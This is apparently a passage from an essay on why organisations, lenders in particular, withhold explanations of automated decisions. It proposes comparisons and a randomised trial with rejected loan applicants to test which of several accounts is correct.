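The argument depends on the organisation wanting what its users want. One interviewee's news team wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform, but could only measure and optimise for fairly short-term results, such as clicks. Explanations could help such a team raise clicks without making readers any better informed. Bhatt and colleagues similarly warn that better models for moderating content may worry some of the people affected. Even when the organisation and its users want the same thing,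 a well-checked model can refuse someone because of a clerical error, which that person is more likely to notice than an engineer.

An explanation of a single decision cannot meet some objectives, such as comparing groups or providing an appeal. Saying that XAI neglects these objectives is misleading, because researchers could work only on them and still need data or institutions from elsewhere. Newman partly accepts this when she asks for independent audits and new liability rules. But the argument does not justify withholding an existing attribution from an applicant who could use it to find a mistake.

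### Evidence that would separate these accounts

Comparing organisations would help show why they don't explain their decisions. If the main cause is technical limits, lenders with simple scorecards should explain far more to applicants than lenders with neural networks. If it is fear of disclosure, lenders should withhold explanations even when a supplier offers them ready-made, but start giving them when the law requires it. If it is who chooses the tools, companies that involve designers or complaints staff in the choice should explain more than similar companies that leave it to engineers.

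American lenders managed to give reasons in credit notices once they had to, which favours the account based on incentives. But they developed the practice with scorecards that were easy to read, so their example doesn't settle the matter for complex models.

A trial could test the rival accounts more directly. A lender would randomly divide rejected applicants into four groups. One group would receive only the refusal, another would be offered the reasons and the data behind them, and a third would be offered a review by someone able to change the decision. The fourth would be offered both the reasons and the review. Each account predicts a different result:

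| Account | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Applicants do not want explanations | Few open the reasons, even when the lender offers them prominently |
| Engineers' checks already protect applicants | Independent auditors find few wrong refusals in any group |
| Applicants need an institution more than an explanation | Reviews correct as many decisions without reasons as with them |
| Organisations neglect a useful explanation | Reviews correct more wrong refusals when applicants also have the reasons |

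The lender would need auditors to examine a random sample of refusals in every group, because a low number of successful appeals could mean that there were few mistakes or that few people noticed them. To judge refusals that involved no clerical error, it would also have to lend to some rejected applicants and see whether they repaid.
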